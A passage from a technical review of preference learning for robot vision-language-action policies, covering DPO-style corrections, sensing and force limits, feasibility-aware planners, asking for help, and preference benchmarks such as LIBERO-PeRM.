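| Whole-rollout preferences, as in GRAPE | 41.5% | 75% | 35% |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 48.0% | 85% | 47% |

With 20 real trials per setting, the rise from 65% to 85% means 17 successes instead of 13, which could easily be chance. Pooling all four settings gives stronger evidence, with 45 successes in 80 trials, compared with 25 for the base policy and 22 for imitation. In simulation, more than half of the gain came from one task, making coffee. The other three tasks improved by 8, 4 and 2 points.

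Imitating the interventions didn't change the success rate, so the new data alone didn't help here. Training with the same type of preference loss but without the extra weighting reached 43.5% success in simulation, so the loss accounts for about 3 of the 7.5 points gained and the weighting for the rest.

However, some of this benefit may come from the term that discourages drift. Plain imitation has no such term, and Xia and colleagues found that it made the policy forget some of what it had learned. After they fine-tuned policies on changed scenes, success on the original versions of three tasks fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with imitation and rose to 45.3% with their method. Imitation with a similar term would have been a fairer baseline for judging what the undesirable actions contributed.

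The method also improved a second VLA, π0-FAST, from 68% to 76% on coffee and from 64% to 74% on stacking. Whole-rollout preferences lowered the same policy to 48% and 52%.

### Practice with success labels and corrections

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used success labels and corrections to train *π∗0.6*, a later relative of π0.5. They pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trained it on demonstrations of each task it had to master. The robot then attempted the task repeatedly. People labeled each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

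Like a comparison of whole rollouts, a single label at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which parts went well. To find out, Amin and colleagues train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. They compare its predictions before and after a stretch of motion to calculate that stretch's advantage, a measure of how much better it went than expected. For example, suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the object had slipped and the prediction had risen to 500, the advantage would have been −150.

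The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, including the failures, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as high or low. At run time, this input is always set to high. This is the conditioning method described earlier, except that the label comes from the value function instead of a person's comparison.

On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and in another test it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. A halved failure rate could mean a rise in success from 80% to 90% or from 40% to 70%, so readers can infer little from it about the policy's initial skill. The value function measures time until success, so gains in speed and reliability both count as progress.

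The headline gains come from combining corrections, success labels and practice. Corrections can introduce motions that the policy lacked, while success labels and practice mostly help it find and repeat its better attempts. A later study tests one of these components separately.

### Paired corrections and a safer form of DPO

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) rewinds a real robot to collect matched pairs, each made up of a failed motion and a correction that start from the same state. When the operator sees a mistake coming, the robot moves back to a point just before the mistake began. A headset shows the camera image from that moment, so the operator can put the objects back where they were and then demonstrate the right motion by remote control.

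Later in the failed stretch, the robot reaches positions that the correction never passed through. For each of these positions, Wu and colleagues construct a preferred action by drawing a smooth path back to the correction and following the correction from there. The rejected action is what the robot did. A few dozen corrections then yield many preference pairs, but every preferred motion still derives from something the operator did.

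Ordinary DPO works badly on such pairs because its loss depends only on the gap between the two actions' scores (the log-ratios of new to old probability). Scores of +1 for the preferred action and −1 for the rejected one give the same loss as scores of −100 and −102. But a policy with scores of −100 and −102 has become far worse at producing the preferred action too. FlowPRO prevents this by adding a penalty on each score r:

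penalty = −½·[ log σ(r) + log σ(−r) ]

The penalty is smallest when the score r is zero. It is about 0.8 when r is +1 or −1 and about 50 when r is −100, so it strongly discourages large drifts in either direction. The full loss also includes an ordinary imitation term for the preferred action.

Wu and colleagues tested this on four two-armed tasks: packing cosmetics into a holder, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, and packing a pencil case. They first trained policies on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task, then ran three rounds of corrections totaling 90 to 161 pairs per task. The table shows final success for π0.5, averaged over three training runs.

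| How the policy learned from corrections | Cosmetics | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, corrections mixed into the demonstrations | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Imitation, corrections sampled more heavily | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Whole-rollout preferences, based on GRAPE | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Good/bad label as an input, based on π∗0.6 | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
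| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

The second row is the best comparison for isolating the preference loss, because it uses the same schedule for mixing corrections with demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks and over both π0 and π0.5, sampling the corrections more heavily added about 5 points to plain imitation, and FlowPRO's loss added about 7 more. Whole-rollout preferences and the good/bad input each added about 2. (The version of π∗0.6 in this test took its labels directly from the operator's corrections and had no value function, so it isn't a test of the full method.)

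A gain of seven points matters when success rates are already high. On the USB task, the failure rate fell by more than half, from 11% to 5%. But imitation had already reached 89% success, so most of the skill came from the demonstrations and corrections. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain from imitating the interventions. FlowPRO's heavier sampling may explain part of the difference, though the policies and tasks also differ.

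A separate test on the cosmetics task after one round shows where the rejected actions help. "Unfamiliar" means the objects started in areas the demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO only | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| FlowPRO (DPO, penalty and imitation) | 94% | 91% |

The preference terms added 4 points to imitation in familiar positions and 16 in unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rejected actions, which push the policy away from nearby failures, whereas imitation never shows it what to avoid. DPO with imitation but without the penalty did slightly worse than imitation alone, and DPO by itself nearly destroyed the policy's performance. Preference training can therefore give poor results because of the loss function, even when the original policy is skilled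 enough and the data are informative enough.

The USB task requires sub-millimetre accuracy, so FlowPRO is good evidence that preference training can improve a precise skill. But the policy started with 389 demonstrations of the task, and each correction contained the motion the policy should have made. Nobody tested whether it could have learned the insertion from comparisons between its own failed attempts. All the experiments used one robot and the developers' own versions of the rival methods.

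### Missing sensing, force control and motions

Suppose a peg catches on the left rim of a hole in half the attempts and on the right rim in the other half, and the gripper hides the contact from the cameras. The images are identical, so a camera-only policy with no other clue produces the same mix of corrections in both cases. Its first correction can be right at most half the time, however well it learns the person's preferences. It may still succeed by trying one side and then the other, and preference learning could make that search more common if the policy already does it sometimes.

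A touch sensor can distinguish the two cases. *ContactDP* (2026) likewise argues that, for VLAs, the most informative signals in contact tasks often arise at the moment of contact and don't appear in camera images. In *TacZero* (2026), a general vision-language model with no robot training inserted a cylindrical peg in 15 of 20 trials with touch readings and 10 of 20 without them. That difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with other results. In *ViTacFormer* (2025), adding touch to the ACT policy raised peg insertion success from 40% to 60%, and a model designed around touch reached 100%. In *PACE*, a camera-only diffusion policy had a 10% success rate at 3 mm clearance and failed completely at tighter clearances.

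Adding a touch sensor doesn't guarantee an improvement, as Xiang and colleagues' tests also showed. On the six contact-rich tasks in *VT-WAM* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts and OmniVTLA, which takes touch as an additional input, in 33.3%. A camera-only model that also predicts how its actions will change the scene reached 56.7%. These models differ in more than their sensors, but the results suggest that a policy has to learn how its actions affect contact. Success with simulated touch also may not carry over to real robots. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model with touch and no camera inserted triangular pegs in 74% of simulated attempts but only 30% of real ones, and pentagonal pegs in 80% of simulated attempts but only 40% of real ones.

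Some precise tasks don't need touch sensing. FlowPRO's robot plugged in the USB lamp 95% of the time with three cameras and no touch sensors. Zhang and colleagues' camera-only model inserted one peg in 90% of real trials and the other in 100% at 0.6 mm. Before blaming a failed insertion on a lack of touch sensing, an engineer should check whether the misalignment is visible in the camera images.

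Comparisons based on video can also miss differences in force. Two insertions may look the same even though one pressed five times as hard, so neither a person nor a reward model trained on video can reliably pick the gentler one. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* scores vision and touch separately, so a contact that looks right can still get a poor score.

A policy that can only command positions may be unable to act on a preference for gentle handling, even if the preference is correct. The force it applies depends on how far inside the object the target position lies and how stiff the arm is, so a small position error can undo the effect of the preference. *Tabero*, a 2026 benchmark and model for gentle manipulation, gives the policy separate commands for force and position, which a fixed controller then carries out. A preference for pressing more lightly can then change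 the force command directly.

Action resolution can set a similar limit. If one of OpenVLA's action dimensions covered movements of up to 5 cm in either direction, its 256 bins would be about 0.4 mm apart, and rounding a single command to the nearest bin could cause an error of up to 0.2 mm. Preference training can make the nearest bin more likely but can't add one between two existing bins. Xia and colleagues' weighting makes training account for the physical distance between bins but doesn't change their spacing. A flow-matching policy avoids the rounding because it outputs continuous values, though the accuracy of the joints and motors still limits the arm's precision.

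Finally, comparisons can't provide a motion that appears in none of the data. Amin and colleagues note that a policy trained by imitation "can only be as performant as the demonstration data". Practice can improve on the demonstrations, but only if some attempt comes close enough to build on. Otherwise, someone has to demonstrate the motion, or the robot has to search for it with a reward for the contact itself, as in OGPO.

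A few corrections may not be enough either. When Xia and colleagues moved the stick in a simulated version of their fitting task, the base policy succeeded in 12% of attempts. They collected 20 rollouts with interventions in the new setting, so the data now included the required motion. Imitation raised success to 18%, and their preference method raised it to 26%.

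## Choosing a plan that the robot can carry out

A robot can sometimes satisfy a preference without getting any better at moving, if its planner can find a way to do so that avoids motions the controller does badly. Suppose a person wants a mug's handle to face outward, but the arm often tips the mug over when it turns the wrist in mid-air. The robot could instead set the mug down first and then push the handle round.

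### Weighing a plan's value against its chance of success

Give each plan a value V, from 0 to 1, for how well its result would suit the person, and a probability p that the robot carries it out. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the planner should pick the plan with the highest

V(plan) · p(plan)

Suppose the shelf is too crowded for the robot to push the handle round, leaving two plans. Turning the wrist before letting go puts the handle where the person wants it (V = 1.0) but works only 30% of the time, so it scores 0.30. Leaving the handle sideways near the front of the shelf is less convenient (V = 0.8) but works 90% of the time, so it scores 0.72. The less convenient placement therefore scores higher, and the wrist turn would overtake it only if its success rate rose above 72%.

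Avoiding an unreliable motion helps only if the person's preference allows an alternative. If the person accepts only a handle that points straight out, V for the sideways placement drops to zero and the best available score is 0.30. Making the wrist turn more reliable can raise that score, but improving the planner can't.

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, built a planner on a rule of this kind:

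P(person satisfied) = P(preference met, if the plan is feasible) · P(plan feasible)

A language model turns the person's instruction into a sequence of skills and writes short Python functions that estimate how likely each action is to suit the person. For each skill, a learned value function estimates the chance that the action is feasible. The planner multiplies these estimates over all the steps and searches for the actions with the highest product. Long plans tend to score badly because even if each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%.

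The product gives an impossible plan a score of zero, however much the person would like the result, so it avoids the problem that Jia and How found with weighted sums. In the mug example, the sum w·V + p, where w is the weight on the preference, favours the unreliable wrist turn whenever w is above 3. With w above 4.5, it would do so even if that motion never worked.

In a study with 18 people, 83% agreed that the robot's plan took their preferences into account, and 94% preferred the system to a baseline planner. Thumm and colleagues assume that a skill's chance of success barely depends on the controller settings, because in their experiments those settings mainly changed the robot's speed. The VLAS results suggest that this assumption won't hold for every policy, because a faster pace there came with far fewer completed subtasks.

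### Learning the robot's limits from failed attempts

A planner that wrongly put the wrist turn's success rate at 80% would choose it, so the rule depends on a good estimate of p. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LITEN, which learns from experience what the robot can do and records it in words instead of numbers. A general vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, breaks a task into steps and commands a VLA called π0.5-DROID to carry them out. The vision-language model then compares the first and last camera images of each step. It writes down whether the step succeeded and, if not, what happened instead and why it may have failed. These notes go into the prompt for the next attempt, and neither model's weights change.

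In one task, the robot had to stack three objects, chosen from three small blocks, two cans and an upside-down plate. The planner often started with the three blocks, which need fine placement. After one failure, it recorded that "the VLA may lack precise top-down placement abilities" and switched to the larger cans and plate. In another task, it learned to avoid a sponge that was too wide for the gripper, so choosing different objects can also work around a hardware limit.

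Shah and colleagues ran ten trials on each of three tasks, with up to five attempts per trial. LITEN's success rate rose over successive attempts, while a planner without feedback almost never completed a task. On one task, performance dropped sharply when the notes left out the explanations and recorded only whether each step had succeeded.

Without fine-tuning, the arm struggled to orient its gripper well enough to grasp small objects, so the team fine-tuned the VLA on 150 demonstrations for each task. Those demonstrations included stacking one small block on another, the motion that the planner later avoided.

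LITEN sometimes treated a lack of skill as an elicitation failure. If the blue block landed beside the green one, the planner might rephrase the command to specify "directly on top of the center of the green block", though more exact wording doesn't help a policy that can't place the block accurately.

The planner could also give too much weight to early luck. Stacking one can on the other worked only some of the time, but if an early attempt succeeded, the planner tended to keep stacking even after several failures. Counting successes and attempts could correct this. Suppose the planner estimates p as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which gives an untried plan a 50% chance of success. One lucky success raises the wrist turn's score to 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the untried sideways placement. After three more failures, the wrist turn's score falls to 0.33 and the planner switches to the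 sideways placement.

None of these tasks tested a user's preference about how to do the job, and the instructions left the choice of objects open. If someone had asked for a stack of the three small blocks, the cans would not have helped.

### Skills that the planner has no command for

A planner can also choose the right next step and have no command that makes the policy do it. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, address this by training a VLA to follow six styles of command:

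- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- single motions, such as "move left" or "open gripper"
- paths for the gripper, written as a series of image coordinates
- points in the image, such as the place where the gripper should grasp
- combinations of these

Other AI models relabelled an existing dataset, turning about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands without any new demonstrations. For example, a recording of someone wiping a table already shows how to grasp a towel and move left, but its original label mentions only the wiping.

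Chen and colleagues had a person act as the planner to find out what the policy could do with good commands. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't drive the arm by remote control. When the person could use any style of command, the policy completed nearly every task. When they could use only one style, whole-task instructions worked worst. Points and paths worked best for objects that the policy couldn't identify by name, and single motions worked best for tasks about left and right.

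The team then replaced the person with a trained planner. Average success was 84.6%, compared with 50.5% for an ordinary OpenVLA policy trained on the same demonstrations with the usual labels. The largest gain, from 8.3% to 83.3%, came when the robot had to put a carrot or mushroom on a plate or in a pot that stood higher than usual. A π0.5 policy improved less, from 61.3% to 83.7%, because it started higher.

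Another experiment kept the policy's skill fixed and changed only the commands available to the planner, this time Gemini 3.0. On ten multi-step tasks, the robot completed an average of 64% of the steps when the planner could use only subtasks, and 84% when it could choose among several styles of command.

One of these tasks was to put a screw on a plate, and the word "screw" did not appear in the policy's training data. When the planner commanded "grasp the screw", the gripper picked up a piece of corn. The planner detected the mistake and commanded the arm to let go. But with only subtasks available, it could do little more than repeat the original command, and the policy again targeted the wrong object. With more command styles available, a planner can point to the screw or direct the gripper towards it without using the word, and progress on this task rose from 30% to 80%. A tester who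 had tried only subtasks might have concluded that the robot couldn't pick up screws.

Chen and colleagues attribute most remaining failure modes to the planner not fully accounting for what the low-level policy can do. For example, the arm puts down an object, the planner gives the correct next step, and the policy picks the same object up again. A command to move away without grasping would probably prevent this, but the planner rarely produces one. The paper gives no count of failures by cause. The near-perfect results with a human planner support the explanation, though that experiment used different tasks from the same broad categories.

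The method depends on varied demonstrations. Chen and colleagues say it can't easily work on LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are too similar. Their own tasks mostly involve grasping and placing household objects with generous tolerances, so even the human planner's results are little evidence of whether the robot could fit a plug into a socket.

### Checking a changed plan against what the robot has done

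A planner that learns only from preferences may favour steps that the controller can't complete. Two methods from 2024 were meant to prevent this in robots with a high-level policy that sets subgoals, such as a gripper position, and a low-level policy that tries to reach them. In *DIPPER*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained the high-level policy with DPO and the low-level policy with reinforcement learning, but they point out that the high-level policy can still choose subgoals that the low-level policy can't reach. Their follow-up, *Hierarchical Preference Optimization* (2024), steers the high-level policy towards feasible subgoals using the low-level policy's value function, which estimates how likely that policy is to reach a subgoal. In simulation, this improved task performance by up to 35% over the baselines. The preferences were generated automatically from task rewards,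 so the tests don't show whether the robot followed a person's wishes.

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, use the demonstrations to check whether a plan is feasible. Their method, ReStruct, starts from a policy with two parts. A state machine records the phases of a task, such as reaching, grasping and placing, and how demonstrators moved between them. A neural controller produces the robot's movements.

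When a user states a preference, ReStruct changes the state machine and leaves the controller alone:

1. A vision-language model translates the preference into a logical formula, such as "pick up the red cube before the blue one". Software turns the formula into a second state machine that accepts only sequences that satisfy it.
2. ReStruct combines the two state machines, which leaves only the paths that both allow.
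3. It replays a sample of the demonstrations through the combined machine and discards any that break the preference. It also removes steps that none of the remaining demonstrations used.
4. The controller chooses its movements from those in the remaining demonstrations, with small corrections.

The replay matters because a plan can be logically correct but physically impossible. Suppose the demonstrations show a can going into a bin and a mug going onto a shelf, and the user now wants the can on the shelf. "Grasp the can, then place it on the shelf" is a valid sequence. But if the robot grasps the can from above, as it might for the bin, the gripper may not fit under the next shelf up.

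Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks with more than one acceptable solution, such as inserting either end of a two-coloured peg, where the preference narrowed the choice of solution. The last three columns give the share of attempts that both completed the task and met the preference.

| Task | ReStruct, success with no preference | ReStruct | ReStruct without replay | π0.5 with the preference in its prompt |
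|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 95.3% | 98.4% | 14.1% | 37.5% |
| Insert a peg | 98.4% | 95.3% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block to two targets | 46.9% | 50.0% | 15.6% | 26.6% |

Without the replay, the combined score for stacking cubes fell from 98.4% to 14.1%, even though the robot could still stack cubes reliably when nobody stated a preference. Pushing the block shows the limit of the method, because the policy succeeded in about half of its attempts both before and after the plan changed.

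Across all preferences tested, ReStruct averaged 70.9% in these simulated tasks and 92.5% on a real arm. In one real task, the arm carried a teapot along a table, with a preference about its path past a power strip. π0.5 delivered the teapot in 81.2% of trials, but it both delivered the teapot and met the preference in only 18.8%. ReStruct did both in every trial. The two had trained on the same demonstrations, which included paths near the strip and far from it, so π0.5's low score looks more like a failure to elicit the skill than a lack of it.

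ReStruct can also recombine behaviours. In the demonstrations for a sorting task, each can went into the bowl of its own colour, but ReStruct followed a request to use different bowls. Every component still has to appear in the demonstrations, and Pan and colleagues leave new skills to future work. A wrong formula leads to the wrong behaviour, because the replay checks each demonstration against the formula, not what the user meant.

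### When an easier plan isn't what the person asked for

In the mug example, the planner chose the sideways placement because it assumed the person would value it at 0.8. Someone with a stiff wrist might value it at 0.2, which would lower its score to 0.18 and make the wrist turn, at 0.30, the better choice. The person can't tell whether the robot made this substitution or misunderstood their preference.

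Silent substitution can also keep the people who maintain the robot from learning that the wrist turn needs more demonstrations, if the logs count each sideways placement as a success. And if the person doesn't complain, a system that learns from past behaviour may infer a preference for the handle sideways.

A robot that asked about every choice would be tiresome, so it can go ahead with the easier plan if that plan meets everything the person has asked for. For example, someone who wants a mug's handle facing outward probably doesn't care whether the robot turned its wrist before or after the mug touched the shelf. But if the person has asked for a particular method or set a firm limit, such as keeping clear of the stove, an easier plan that violates either should have a value of zero.

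Between these cases, the robot should ask if the answer could change its choice and is worth the interruption. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to value the sideways placement at 0.8 or at 0.1. Without asking, it would choose sideways, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. If it asks, it can choose sideways in the first case and the wrist turn in the second, for an average of (0.72 + 0.30)/2 = 0.51. Asking is worthwhile if the bother to the person is less than about 0.1 on the same scale.

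When no plan is good enough, the robot should report that. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to act, ask a question or request help. The policy samples several action sequences, a learned model predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words. A vision-language model then picks the description that best matches the instruction, or "none of the above". An earlier method, KnowNo, asks questions when a planner is uncertain, but it assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses.

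Vision-language models are often overconfident, and Yuan and colleagues found that an uncorrected one may pick a faulty option when it should reject them all. They correct this with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to set a probability threshold. The system keeps every option above it. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives "handle outward" 0.55, "handle sideways" 0.30 and every other option less than 0.2, two options remain and the robot asks which one the person wants. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to step in.

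The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. If the user allows an error rate of 10%, the system should choose the right response in at least 90% of situations, provided they resemble the examples used to set the threshold. In ambiguous situations, the method improved on uncorrected steering by 30%. However, it still relies on predicted outcomes to judge what the robot can do. If the learned model predicts that a peg will go in when it will catch on the rim, the vision-language model will base its choice on a wrong description.

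When a person steps in, Yuan and colleagues use the corrections to train an additional network that adjusts the base policy's actions. Reporting a limit therefore gives the robot data for overcoming it, which it would not get by switching to an easier plan.

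## Benchmarks that score task success and preference satisfaction separately

A benchmark that only checks whether a mug is on the shelf counts an attempt as a success even if the robot leaves the handle against the wall. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) also scores how the robot did the task. It has 312 tasks and builds on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that VLS and PrefPI also used.

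### The same task with and without a preference

The benchmark covers 37 preferences:

- Eight motion preferences concern the path or its timing, such as "speed up", "move higher" or "keep away from stove".
- Fourteen skill preferences change how the robot performs a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it.
- Fifteen user-profile preferences change which object or place the robot chooses, such as "prefer red objects" or "middle drawer for kitchenware".

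User profiles, like the preferences in the VLAS tests, cover more than how a robot should carry out a task. But Li, Tang and colleagues word the user-profile tasks loosely so that the goal stays the same with or without the preference.

The prompt states the task and then the preference, so in most of the tests the policy doesn't have to work out what the person wants. Failures should therefore come mainly from elicitation or skill.

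Each task has two versions, one with a preference and one without. For motion and skill preferences, the scene and the task instruction are identical in both versions. For user profiles, the scene changes slightly, for example to include a red object of the right type. If a policy does well without the preference and badly with it, the scene is probably not the cause of the difference.

The demonstrations also help to rule out hardware limits, because they show that the simulated arm can satisfy the preferences, at least under a scripted controller. A person demonstrated each skill once, and a motion planner generated many variations. The system tested each proposed scene and plan in simulation and rejected those that failed the task or violated the preference.

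### A satisfaction score that requires success

Li, Tang and colleagues report the task success rate (SR) and a preference satisfaction score (SA):

SA = (1/N) · Σ 1[rollout n succeeds] · d_n

N is the number of rollouts. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the rollout reaches the task's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The label d_n measures how well the rollout met the preference, and can be 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. A failed rollout adds nothing to SA, however closely it followed the preference.

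A lack of skill can therefore lower SA as much as ignoring a preference does. Suppose two robots each make 100 attempts at the mug task, and every attempt gets a label of 0 or 1. The first robot always gets the mug onto the shelf but turns the handle outward only half the time. The second always turns the handle outward but tips the mug over half the time. Both have an SA of 50%, but the first has an SR of 100% and the second an SR of 50%.

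The average label among successful rollouts is SA divided by SR, which is 0.5 for the first robot and 1 for the second. Li, Tang and colleagues don't report this ratio, but readers can calculate it from their results.

The labels come from different measurements for each type of preference. For motion preferences, software measures properties of the trajectory, such as its distance from the stove. For skill preferences, software checks key points of the motion, and a vision-language model inspects images. For user profiles, software checks which objects the robot handled. People also reviewed samples of the generated demonstrations and their labels, and initially disagreed on 11.8% of them, so small differences in the ratio may not be meaningful.

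Li, Tang and colleagues don't define the label 1/4 in the main text or appendices, but the results give some indication of what it means.

### π0.5 before and after preference training

The table compares an off-the-shelf π0.5 policy with one fine-tuned on demonstrations of the preferences. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The last column is calculated from the other two.

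| Preference and test | SR | SA | SA/SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, off the shelf | 97.5% | 24.4% | 0.25 |
| Motion, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 85.4% | 0.95 |
| Skill, off the shelf | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| Skill, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Skill, fine-tuned, unseen layouts | 28.6% | 26.9% | 0.94 |
| User profile, off the shelf | 19.1% | 19.1% | 1.00 |
| User profile, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 85.2% | 0.98 |
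| User profile, fine-tuned, unseen layouts | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.61 |

(The paper also gives an overall SA for each off-the-shelf model. For π0.5 it is 37.9%, which is higher than all three of its category scores, and the same thing happens with three of the other five models. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so the category scores are safer to use.)

On skill preferences, the off-the-shelf policy completed every task but scored only 25% on satisfaction. The ratio of satisfaction to success was also 0.25 for this policy on motion preferences and for the related policy π0-FAST on skill preferences. Most likely, nearly all of these successes were labeled 1/4, which would make that the usual label for a rollout that does the task in the ordinary way. If so, the policy may have ignored the preference every time, rather than following it a quarter of the time. Successes don't automatically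 get this label, though, since two other models had a ratio of only 0.05 on skill preferences.

The 100% success rate covers only π0.5's usual motions, so it doesn't show whether the policy could grasp a mug by its handle.

After fine-tuning, the ratio rose to 0.97, so nearly every successful rollout met the preference. Success fell from 100% to 78.9%. The choice of training data accounts for at least some of that drop, so harder motions such as handle grasps can't explain all of it. The two policies come from different checkpoints. The off-the-shelf one already succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at ordinary LIBERO tasks without a preference, while all the fine-tuned versions started from the π0.5 base model. Another fine-tuned version, trained on a mixture of preference demonstrations and ordinary LIBERO data, scored 89.3% on both SR and SA for skill preferences.

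On unseen layouts, the fine-tuned policy's SA fell to 26.9%, almost the same as the off-the-shelf policy's 25.0%. SA alone doesn't show that the two policies had different problems. The off-the-shelf policy always succeeded at the task but largely ignored the preference, so it needs to respond better to the preference. The fine-tuned policy usually failed at the task but met the preference when it succeeded, so it needs to become more reliable in new scenes. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts worked better than collecting more in each layout.

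### Preferences followed in failed rollouts

The ratio covers only successful rollouts. On unseen layouts, the fine-tuned policy failed more than 70% of the time on skill preferences, and the causes of those failures are unknown. The arm may have reached for the handle and missed, gone to where the mug stood in training, or grasped the mug's body and dropped it.

Counting only successful attempts can bias the ratio. Suppose a robot reaches for the handle, as preferred, in 80 of 100 attempts and completes 20 of those. In the other 20 attempts it grasps the body, and it completes 18. Its SR is 38%, its SA is 20%, and the ratio of SA to SR is 0.53. The robot tried to follow the preference 80% of the time, but most of those attempts failed and were not counted. The ratio can also overstate how often a policy follows the preference, if the policy does so only in layouts that resemble its training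 and succeeds mainly in those same layouts.

In the user-profile results, the off-the-shelf π0.5 scored 19.1% on both SR and SA, and the two scores were also identical for each of the other five models. This is probably because the success check usually required the preferred object, so a robot that ignored the preference and put away the green mug instead of the red one would also fail the task. Otherwise, equal but low scores would suggest a robot that follows preferences but lacks skill. The policy's 97.6% success without preferences supports the first explanation, though it doesn't prove that π0.5 could handle the added objects. The success check can't always have required full satisfaction, because the two scores differ on unseen layouts.

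The ratio of SA to SR can still change how a result is interpreted. Li, Tang and colleagues write that mixing in ordinary LIBERO data weakened the learning of motion preferences, citing a fall in SR on those tasks from 90.0% to 66.9%. SA also fell, from 85.4% to 66.1%, but the ratio rose from 0.95 to 0.99. SA fell because the policy failed more tasks outright, not because it completed more of them in the wrong style.

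Two experiments tested pairs of preferences, A and B. In the first, the policy learned A and B separately and then had to satisfy both at once. It scored 25.0% on both task success and satisfaction, so every success was fully satisfactory. In the second, it learned A alone and A together with B, and then had to follow B alone. It completed more tasks, 37.5%, but scored 0% on satisfaction. The demonstrations with both preferences had contained the behaviour for B, so the zero score looks more like a failure to elicit that behaviour than a missing motion.

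A preference that conflicts with the task can also produce failures that look like a lack of skill. When the two were incompatible, the policy completed the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%.

### Stated and implied preferences

One part of LIBERO-PeRM comes closer to testing preference inference by replacing the separate preference line with a prompt that conveys the preference through context. In one task, the robot has to put a white mug on a plate, and the prompt adds that the mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch. The robot should pick it up by the handle. In another task, "guests will use them immediately" replaces "speed up".

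With explicit preferences, the policy trained only on preference data scored 85.0% on task success (SR) and 82.5% on preference satisfaction (SA). With contextual prompts, it scored 44.0% and 42.6%. The policy that also trained on ordinary LIBERO data scored 84.6% and 84.5% with explicit preferences, and 72.8% and 70.1% with contextual prompts. Switching to contextual prompts therefore lowered satisfaction by about 40 points for the first policy but only 14 for the second.

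These drops are at best a rough measure of how well the policies infer a preference. The contextual prompts use tasks from several parts of the benchmark, while the explicit scores come from one part, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. Some contextual prompts also keep the key words of the preference, which leaves little to infer.

Most of the drop was in SR. The ratio stayed at 0.97 for the first policy and fell only from 1.00 to 0.96 for the second. Missed hints alone don't easily explain this pattern. A policy that missed the hint about the hot mug should grasp the body and still put the mug on the plate, which would lower the ratio but keep SR high. Perhaps the unfamiliar wording disrupted the whole attempt, especially for the policy that had only seen prompts in one format. Or many of the failures may have come from user-profile tasks, where a missed hint can make the robot fail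 the task itself. Separate scores for each kind of preference would help to decide between these explanations.

### Counting every rollout

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) measures preference following over all rollouts, including failed ones. The paper presents a training method rather than a benchmark, but its experiments keep three measures separate.

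The method is for a new task whose demonstrations show several styles that nobody has labelled. Some demonstrators may have grasped a cup near its base and others near its rim, for instance. Training has two stages:

1. On earlier tasks with labels, one network learns to act on a stated preference and to recognise the preference in a short clip. It answers questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?"
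2. A frozen copy of the network labels the 100 demonstrations of the new task. The policy then trains on them with those labels in its prompts.

The simulated tests covered five choices, each with two options: grasp height, release height, distance from an obstacle, grasp direction, and placement in the centre or corner. Recognition accuracy is the share of demonstrations that the network labels correctly. Preference following is the share of rollouts that follow the command, and task success is the share that complete the task. The baseline was plain fine-tuning on the new demonstrations with only the task instruction.

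| Average over five choices | Recognition | Following | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | not applicable | 59.4% | 88.0% |
| Self-labelled training | 96.4% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

(The abstract gives 84.8% for following. The five results average 83.8%, which is also the figure in the introduction.)

With two options tested equally often, a policy that ignores the command should still match it in about half of its rollouts. If a policy follows the command in a share q of rollouts and matches it by chance in half of the rest, its overall match rate is q + (1 − q)/2. Plain fine-tuning's 59.4% then corresponds to q = 19%, and self-labelled training's 83.8% to q = 68%. The difference in q is about 49 percentage points, twice the difference in the raw rates.

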